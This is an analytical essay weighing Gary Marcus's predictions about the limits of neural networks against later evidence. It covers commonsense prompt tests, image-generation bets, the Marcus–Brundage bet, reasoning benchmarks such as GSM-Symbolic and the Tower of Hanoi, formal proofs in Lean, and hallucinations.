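In January 2020 Marcus tested GPT-2 by having it continue simple passages. In one passage, someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. It continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus wrote that the blank-slate view of the mind had been given every advantage in GPT-2 and had so far failed, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

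In August 2020 Marcus and Davis published a second list in MIT Technology Review, this time of things GPT-3 got wrong. In one passage, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 added, "You are now dead."

In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) later tried 15 of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3, nine from the first list and six from the second. The older models had failed all 15. In 2023 someone gave the same prompts to GPT-4.

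| Prompts | Original model | Newer GPT-3 (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from January 2020 | GPT-2: 0 | 5 to 7 | 9 |
| Six from August 2020 | GPT-3: 0 | 4.5 | 6 |

The first 2022 score is a range because two answers were debatable. In one, the newer GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", although most people who grow up in Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell one another that they are fluent in English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess at how a real text would continue. When he reworded the prompt to be about such a person's first language, the model's answer was English. The model also gave the wrong location for the keys left in the pub, but got a similar case right when he asked a direct question. Some failures of this kind therefore come from how the tester posed the problem.

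Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the older models had failed, so he could not have noticed if the new one did worse on others. This kind of selection also exaggerates progress, because a model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each prompt right and a tester keeps only its failures, the same model will get about half of those right on a second try without having improved. When Davis compared the two versions of GPT-3 on the full set of Technology Review questions, he found a more modest gain. The newer version gave fewer absurd answers but did worse on some questions.

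A model that was right half the time would match GPT-4's perfect score about once in 33,000 attempts, so luck cannot explain it, but GPT-4 might have seen the published prompts in training. Marcus had already noted in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that companies kept their training data secret, so it could have included the prompts. Alexander tested for this in 2022 by trying a similar example alongside each prompt, and found no sign of it. One person who reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4 also got good answers. Neither check was thorough, but models now routinely answer new questions of this sort, so the examples no longer demonstrate a limitation of language models.

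### Six classes of problem

Marcus conceded that newer models had fixed some of his examples, but said the important question was whether the general problems persisted. The Technology Review article had sorted these problems into six classes: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and individuals, and non sequiturs. He asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a model had solved any of them.

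This was a fair challenge in 2022. Researchers had just discovered that GPT-3 did better on some sets of problems if the prompt included "Let's think step by step". Davis got GPT-3 to fail with that phrase on his first attempt, by asking when a cow that had died yesterday would be alive again. It answered nine months, on the grounds that a new cow takes that long to be born. But the evidence was informal. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so they had tried only about 150 examples with a stranger's help, and Marcus said that such tests could give only "a pretty good hunch".

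Marcus offered to bet Alexander that, with a day of unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected the same. Since both men expected this result, it couldn't show which of them was right. The prediction was also easy to satisfy because it set no limit on the number of questions, so a patient tester could find plenty of failures even if the model got only one question in a hundred wrong.

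Marcus thought the failures showed that language models lacked an internal model of the world, while Alexander suspected that they had a weak version of what people have. Alexander asked a five-year-old the questions, and the child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is too small a sample to generalize from, but few people would conclude from that score that five-year-olds have no model of the world. Marcus needs a further reason to think that a language model's mistakes show that it lacks a mechanism rather than that the mechanism works poorly.

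Alexander also made a forecast that is easier to score, giving a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He suggested beating a ten-year-old as a standard, and current models would very likely do so on questions like those in the two lists. Marcus was right that the six classes would outlast GPT-3, but they are now a poor description of where models fail. He was more successful in predicting that larger models would remain unreliable, as the best systems of 2026 still are.

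### A three-year bet about pictures

Image generators offer a simple test of compositionality, because anyone can see whether a picture matches its prompt. In 2022, when asked for an astronaut with a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 often put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected somewhat better models to solve such problems soon. A reader, Vitor, replied that solving them would require a real internal model of the world and was probably as hard as building general AI.

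They bet $100 on five prompts. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, lists them:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
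- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the best available system would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten was correct in every detail.

| Date | System | Prompts correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Staff at Surge, a data-labelling company |
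| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern |

Alexander had claimed victory after three months, when he judged that Imagen had gotten three of the five pictures right. Surge's staff accepted the cat but not the other two, because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and later decided that the strict judges had been right, since the early systems seemed to get some pictures right by coincidence, whereas ChatGPT 4o got all five on the first try.

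ChatGPT 4o still failed a harder prompt that combined a fox in lipstick, a red basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven with a key. Alexander compared the failure to that of a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, because the prompt remains available to the system the whole time.

Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won the bet but rejected the implication, in the opening of Alexander's post, that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so a company could have trained its system on pictures made to fit them. Marcus asked the same system for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in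 a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

Marcus also argued that a few outputs rarely reveal how a system works, because different mechanisms can produce the same answer. This is a good objection to Alexander's conclusion, but it applies equally to Marcus's practice of using a few of a model's mistakes to infer what it lacks.

Davis (2025) had better evidence because he repeated a fixed set of tests. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, he gave ChatGPT 17 prompts he had last tried in November 2024. The system had three chances at each, and he described what was wrong after each failure. In November it had failed 11 of the 17, and in July 2025 it failed four. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge. It still added a pair of ordinary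 wings to an aeroplane with eagle's wings, and it still could not draw a sensible chain on a bicycle without wheels. It also failed a new prompt for a bicycle with both pedals visible.

Davis's prompts were public too, so leakage could have affected his results. But his set included prompts that the system had passed before, so he would have noticed if it had got worse on those, and as a critic he had no reason to mark generously. He called the system "very substantially improved". Some of the remaining mistakes came less from failing to combine words than from not knowing how things work, such as that a bicycle chain forms a loop.

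Marcus's 2022 essay "Horse Rides Astronaut" described the failures of image generators. A horse riding an astronaut is a visual counterpart of "Mary loves John", since a system that relies only on which things usually appear together will put the astronaut on the horse. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 that showed, as the prompt had requested, a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. The astronaut had strangely long, gripping toes, and the system had added a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". One picture is not enough to establish how often the system succeeds, but it shows how much the failures have changed since 2022.

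Vitor's prediction about the five examples was wrong. Marcus thought that bet was stupid and did not take part. But after finding half a dozen clear failures of compositionality in under an hour, he predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. It is too early to judge his prediction.

### Did deep learning hit a wall?

Marcus's best-known prediction about scale is the title of his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, published a few days after his first reply to Alexander, Marcus called the earlier essay "much lampooned but basically accurate". He said the wall consisted of the abilities that do not improve as models grow. He cited BIG-bench, a huge collection of tests with 442 authors, on which larger models did better at many tasks but not all. The BIG-bench paper concluded that some of the remaining problems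 would need new approaches, not just scale.

The title is a stronger claim than this explanation, and as a forecast about deep learning it was wrong. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, show how quickly models improved. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best score was 2% shortly before OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 24% around the end of 2024. It was 40.7% a year later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts it at 94% by September 2026. By November, Aaronson (2026) was jokingly using "stochastic parrots", a critics' nickname for language models, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

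The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was nearly a pure test of scale alone, since Marcus describes GPT-3 as "pretty much just GPT-2 but bigger". GPT-3 solved many of the problems he had found in GPT-2 only months earlier, so he had given up on scale too soon, at least for those problems. Later comparisons are harder to interpret because companies changed their training methods as well as the size of their models.

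One of Marcus's clearest promises is almost impossible to score, because nobody has built the kind of model it depends on, or seems likely to. Aaronson asked for tasks that GPT-10 would fail if it involved no new ideas. Marcus answered that he would post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 was just a bigger GPT-3 and could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and tell people when to laugh.

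Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists a February 2025 article of his under a headline claiming that pure scaling "has failed to produce AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That was literally true, but it doesn't show that scaling had stopped helping. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a reply from the same month, argues that scaling will run out at some point but "clearly hasn't yet". It describes reasoning models as language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. Their success is evidence against Marcus if that training counts as another form of scaling, but evidence for him if it counts as a new idea.

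In 2022 he and Alexander had put numbers on their disagreement:

| Claim about reaching general intelligence | Marcus | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| It will need a paradigm shift | 90% | 60% |
| It will need symbol manipulation as part of the mix | 80% | 34% |

Marcus saw less than a 20% chance that scaling existing kinds of network would be enough. Alexander objected mainly that each GPT had answered more questions than the one before, so he saw no reason to expect improvement to stop short of human ability. Marcus replied that he had never claimed to have proved anything. He thought companies had spent unusually large sums testing scaling, and that the remaining failures were evidence for trying something else.

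The two positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests, since Alexander also thought a paradigm shift was more likely than not. Nobody can score these probabilities until people agree that general intelligence has arrived, and even then they may disagree about what produced it. Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system that had, for example, a memory for symbolic statements. He also acknowledged that he could be right that a shift is needed but wrong about which one.

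### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is a better test because its terms are more specific. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

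At these odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile (20,000 ÷ 22,000). The financial risk is smaller than it looks, because both have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, and the result only determines the choice of charity. Soon after the bet began, however, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

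No single system has to be able to do all the tasks, but ten separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task could count even if nobody had built a system for it. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, which will make it harder for either of them to reinterpret the result later.

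The evidence so far varies a great deal from task to task:

1. **Follow a new film**, know when to laugh and explain the characters' motives without inventing anything. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, thought that at the end of 2025 AI could perhaps pass the reading task below, but did not mention this one as a possible success.
2. **Read a new novel** and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text. This is the task that Taylor thought AI could perhaps do. The judges would have to decide how many mistakes "reliably" allows.
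3. **Write short biographies and obituaries** as good as those in the New York Times, without obvious hallucinations. Current models write fluently enough, but in September 2026 Marcus still put making things up first among their weaknesses.
4. **Learn almost any new video game** within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence for success on any of the ten tasks, but those games are small and simple next to most commercial ones.
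5. **Write persuasive legal briefs** without inventing any cases. One invented case is enough to fail, so a low average rate of hallucination may not be low enough.
6. **Reliably write bug-free programs** of more than 10,000 lines from an ordinary description. Todd reports that by April 2026, AI could complete tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability, according to tests by the evaluator METR. A program this long would normally take a person much longer, and 80% is well short of "reliably".
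7. **Write Pulitzer-calibre books** with little or no human help. *Hurtling through 2026* considers a related goal, a text adventure game with ten hours of excellent play from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models that assessed the goal in mid-2026 agreed that AI had clearly not reached it.
8. **Write Oscar-calibre screenplays** with little or no human help. In 2025 the film-maker Paul Schrader thought that even the first AI feature film was about two years away. A screenplay is less work than a whole film, but the standard here is far higher.
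9. **Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries** with little or no human help. AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, most of them from a single prompt. It also found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but with months of guidance from the mathematician Levent Alpöge. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science here, and whether any of these results shifted a paradigm.
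10. **Translate proofs from the mathematical literature** into a form that a computer can check. A later clarification asks for success on 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of checkable code, but Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that it came without a paper that people could read. It shows that AI can write formal proofs on an enormous scale, which is slightly different from translating someone else's.

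In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026), Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". He wrote this before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and before the mathematical results of October and November. Those results make his count look too low for late 2026, at least if the judges read the fourth and tenth tasks generously.

Marcus has not treated the Riemann proof as a sign of general intelligence. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that current AI could not have achieved it alone. He also stresses that it depended on Lean, the symbolic system that checked the proof, and on a library of two million lines of mathematics that people had written over many years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. These points matter for the ninth task, which allows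 little human help, but using Lean is no obstacle to the tenth, which is meant to produce something a symbolic system can check.

Brundage wins the bet only if AI fails no more than two of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can write neither a prize-winning book nor a prize-winning screenplay by then, it will have to succeed at all eight of the others, including every task it could fail by inventing a single fact.

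### How the optimists did

Optimists have also made many predictions that failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true. It was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The other four were one by Hinton that radiologists would become obsolete, one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would soon write 90% of code, one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one by Elon Musk.

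In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million both times, and Musk did not reply. Musk deserves blame for moving the date if critics deserve it for finding new examples whenever the old ones fail.

Loud predictions are a biased sample, however. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and half of whom expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts for the end of 2025 were specific enough to score:

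| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

People who expected fast progress were therefore about right on mathematics, slightly too optimistic about software and too pessimistic about the rest. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the next 18 months of progress and found that most underestimated its pace, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd estimates that what the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

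The size of an error matters as well as whether a prediction came true. The AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin, writing as Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these famous mathematical problems, in November 2026. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for a comparable achievement was about 2054. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee such rapid progress in mathematics. According to Todd, Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

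Marcus's own yearly lists have done much better. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. One was that no system would solve more than four of the Brundage tasks that year, and Taylor agrees that none did. But some of the predictions were safe ones, because a yearly prediction that general intelligence will not arrive is correct every year until it does.

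Other predictions were about business. Since 2023 Marcus has warned that AI companies would fight price wars, that none would keep a lasting technical lead and that profits would be hard to find. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) considers these warnings vindicated. Profits have been elusive, although revenue has grown much faster than even the enthusiasts in Epoch AI's survey expected. But these predictions provide almost no evidence about whether neural networks need symbols, because a company can make or lose money whether or not its system reasons well.

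## Can reasoning models follow rules through long or altered problems?

Mistakes on easy problems are better evidence of whether a network follows rules than profits are. A program that adds up a shopping bill gives the right total whoever the customer is and whatever else they say. If a model applies rules in the same way, changing the names and numbers in a problem or adding an irrelevant remark should not affect its accuracy.

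Long problems test something slightly different from altered ones. Someone who knows how to add can still make a mistake in a column of a thousand numbers, so failing on a long problem shows that they don't apply the rule reliably, but not that they don't know it. Researchers at Apple published well-known tests of both kinds, one on altered problems in 2024 and one on long problems in 2025.

### Oliver's kiwis

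Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, started with GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. These are some of the 25 models' scores:

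| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The last two are early reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to write out intermediate steps before answering.

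The evidence from changing the names and numbers in problems is weak. Several small models did worse, perhaps because they had seen the original questions in training, but GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Other researchers objected to the statistical test used for the comparison, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

Extra conditions had a larger effect on most models, though o1-preview lost only two points. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. The harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill over $10, so the answer is $18. This takes more steps, so even someone who understood every condition would have more chances to make a mistake.

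The best evidence against the models comes from problems with irrelevant remarks added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Several models did no better when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the remark.

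Some of the other remarks are less clearly irrelevant. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donations, but a reader could reasonably think the question is about what remains. The kiwi problem doesn't have this ambiguity, because no sensible reading leaves the small kiwis out of the count. Mirzadeh and colleagues also didn't give the problems to people. When researchers added distractors to a reading test in 2017, people's scores fell too, though by much less than models' scores.

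These models are now more than two years old. Newer models that have solved open problems in mathematics would very probably count the kiwis correctly, but irrelevant remarks could still sometimes mislead them.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step of a problem right with probability p, that its mistakes are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the answer. Its chance of completing t steps correctly is then p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps correctly only about 37% of the time. LeCun made a similar argument about large language models (LLMs) in 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

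Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the same formula has an encouraging side. The number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s is:

number of steps ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets a model handle problems ten times as long, although the improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps.

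To see whether real models behave like this, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of common words, each with a number attached. In each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. When they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

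Accuracy also fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate. The researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes, and models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. A program keeping a running total would carry an old error forward but would not start adding less accurately, so this result is good evidence that these models were not simply applying a rule for addition. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

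Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 managed only a few without it, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100. With at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But the numbers can be added in any order, so the task is easier than one in which every step depends on the one before.

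### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made as long as desired. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks and taking pairs of people across a river.

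The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of moderate size, but beyond a certain size all the models solved almost none. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were usually well under their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method for two of the puzzles into the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, but the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that researchers needed to study models' capacity for symbol manipulation, and cited Marcus's book.

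The collapse is less mysterious than it looks, because every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A solution with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so a constant error rate would have these effects:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
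| 20 | 1,048,575 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right goes from usually solving the puzzle to almost never solving it when three disks are added. Accumulating errors would also explain why the instructions didn't help. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models could already apply the method, since they made many correct moves before going wrong.

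Not all the results fit this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after about 100 moves with ten disks but before the 50th move with 12, even though the rules are the same. It also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, although it could reliably make the 31 moves needed for five disks. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that this is because the web has fewer examples of the river puzzle. If so, the model relied partly on having seen similar solutions, as critics would expect.

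### Were the puzzles fair?

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that its human author says Claude Opus mostly wrote, argues that the test counted a limit on output length as a failure of reasoning. Models could produce at most 64,000 tokens, and a puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, which leaves fewer than two tokens per move. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing at eight disks, where it had about 250 tokens per move, so the limit cannot explain where the collapse began.

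The reply also objects that some of the puzzles were impossible. When the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules, so a model that failed to get them across had made no mistake. This is a serious flaw in the results for large river puzzles, but the three-pair puzzle can be solved.

Finally, the reply recommends accepting answers in other forms, such as a short program that prints the moves. Writing the program would show that a model could describe the method, but Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether it could carry the method out by itself.

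Later experiments support the explanation based on small errors. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle in which the disks had random labels, so a memorised solution would be useless. The prompt explained that the disk to move is given by the position of the last 1 in the move's number, written in binary. Move 12 is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy declined with length as it would if small random errors accumulated. Such errors are therefore enough to account for the decline, though other causes could still contribute.

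*LEAD* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that an overall score does not separate. A model may choose the wrong move, or it may choose the right one but write down the resulting position incorrectly. The second is a failure to track the puzzle's state, and it can happen even when the model applies the rule for choosing moves perfectly.

### Voting on every move

A system doesn't have to be free of errors if it can catch them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this idea to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. They asked for one move at a time:

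1. A fresh copy of the model receives the current position and returns a move and the new position.
2. Other copies answer the same question, until one answer has k more votes than any other.
3. An ordinary program passes the winning position to the next set of copies.

The program also throws away badly formatted answers, because a model that gets the format wrong is more likely to have got the move wrong too. If there is only one plausible wrong answer and the copies err independently, the chance of choosing the right one is:

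1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 99%, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million moves, which gives only a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. In the experiment, the system made more than a million moves without an error, using a fairly small model without special training in reasoning.

The copies have to vote after every move. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on finished answers helped only a little, which makes sense because long answers can go wrong in many different ways. Voting also fails if most copies share a misconception, such as thinking they should subtract the small kiwis.

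The experiment shows that a network can apply a rule correctly to position after position, but not that it could have done the whole task alone, since people divided the task into steps and an ordinary program stored the position and counted the votes. Still, needing help with errors doesn't prove that a system lacks rules. Meyerson and colleagues note that conventional computers also lose and flip bits, and depend on error correction to compensate.

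### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, formal proof is a more effective check than voting. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the basic rules of logic. Alpöge and Claude's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a formal proof.

Besides running the code, a person checking such a proof has to make sure that the code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because it accidentally allows all the numbers to be zero. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had already vetted the statement, that two tools confirmed Alpöge's code proves exactly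 that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks, and his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

The proof is therefore correct, but that is little evidence of how often Claude makes mistakes. A model that got one line in a million wrong would have about a one in 24 million chance of writing 17 million correct lines in a row. With a checker, it can discard a bad step and try again, so errors add time instead of making failure nearly certain. If the checker catches each mistake at once, 100 steps take about 101 attempts on average at 99% accuracy, and 200 at 50% accuracy.

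However, a checker can only reject bad steps, not suggest good ones or decide which intermediate results are worth proving. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 and failed, though it improved a known result about it. Lean was already available then, so the checker alone can't explain the success in November. Alpöge's guidance deserves some of the credit, but Claude still had to supply a great many valid steps.

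A result from October involved less human help. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments, and most computer scientists believed that every method would need exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a formal proof in Lean.

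The algorithm is fast only in theory, on sufficiently large problems. OpenAI found a similar one at about the same time, and Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this one tries every possibility on any problem that could fit in a computer's memory. That makes it useless in practice, but the discovery is no less abstract. The discovery is strong evidence that a network can reason about variables and rules in a new way, but weaker evidence that it can do so accurately without help, because Anthropic does not say in its account whether the model could run code or use a proof checker during its search.

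Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are a better test of that. OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers in October, about 400 of them without any Lean code. Xena reports that three of these 400 have been retracted because of a sign error, a common slip in calculation. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean specialists write that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally". Three failures among 400 papers would be an impressive record for arguments this long, but mathematicians probably haven't checked them all.

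## Do hallucinations come from a lack of explicit knowledge?

Lean can check every line of a proof, but no such checker exists for most of what people ask language models, such as where an actor was born. Models sometimes answer these questions with a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. Critics blame the way networks store knowledge. A database keeps a separate record for each person, whereas a network spreads everything it has learned over the same weights, so critics expect facts about similar people to blend. A rival explanation, mostly from researchers at OpenAI, is that some facts are too rare for any system to learn from text, however it stores knowledge, and that the usual tests reward models for guessing.

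### A British actor from Los Angeles

In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus goes through the errors in his favourite recent example, an AI-written biography of his friend, the actor Harry Shearer. The biography was right that Shearer voices many characters in The Simpsons and played the bass player in the film This Is Spinal Tap. But it got the bass player's name wrong, linked Shearer to Jaws and called him British. Shearer is from Los Angeles, which anyone can check on Wikipedia in a few seconds.

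Marcus compares the model to someone filling in the blanks of a template, "[person] is a [nationality] [profession] known for [work]", with whatever words usually appear nearby. Many comedians and voice actors are British, so "British" is likely to appear in a description of one. He explains an older error the same way. In 2023, a reader sent him an AI-written claim that he kept a pet chicken named Henrietta. He has no chicken, but another Gary, Gary Oswalt, illustrated a book with Henrietta in the title.

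The physicist Brian Greene told Marcus about a similar case in the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*. Around 2022, ChatGPT told Greene that he was married to the opera singer Renée Fleming, with whom he had once done an event. When he asked whether they had children, it listed Fleming's children.

The argument about individuals goes back to Marcus's 2001 book and its example of the cats Felix and Morris. The book quotes Donald Norman, who pointed out in 1986 that if John and Helene each eat a sandwich, a system has to represent two sandwiches. Norman thought this was easy with symbols and hard for networks. Marcus adds that people need records of individuals even to learn what is typical. Someone who lives alone with a three-legged dog sees three legs nearly every time they see a dog, but still believes that dogs normally have four, because they count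 each dog once, however often they see it.

*Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* reprints a 2019 passage in which Marcus and Davis made "tracking of individuals" central to their recipe for general intelligence. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus complained that one can search a database for every entry with a certain ZIP code, but GPT-3 had no internal structure that anyone could search or check this way.

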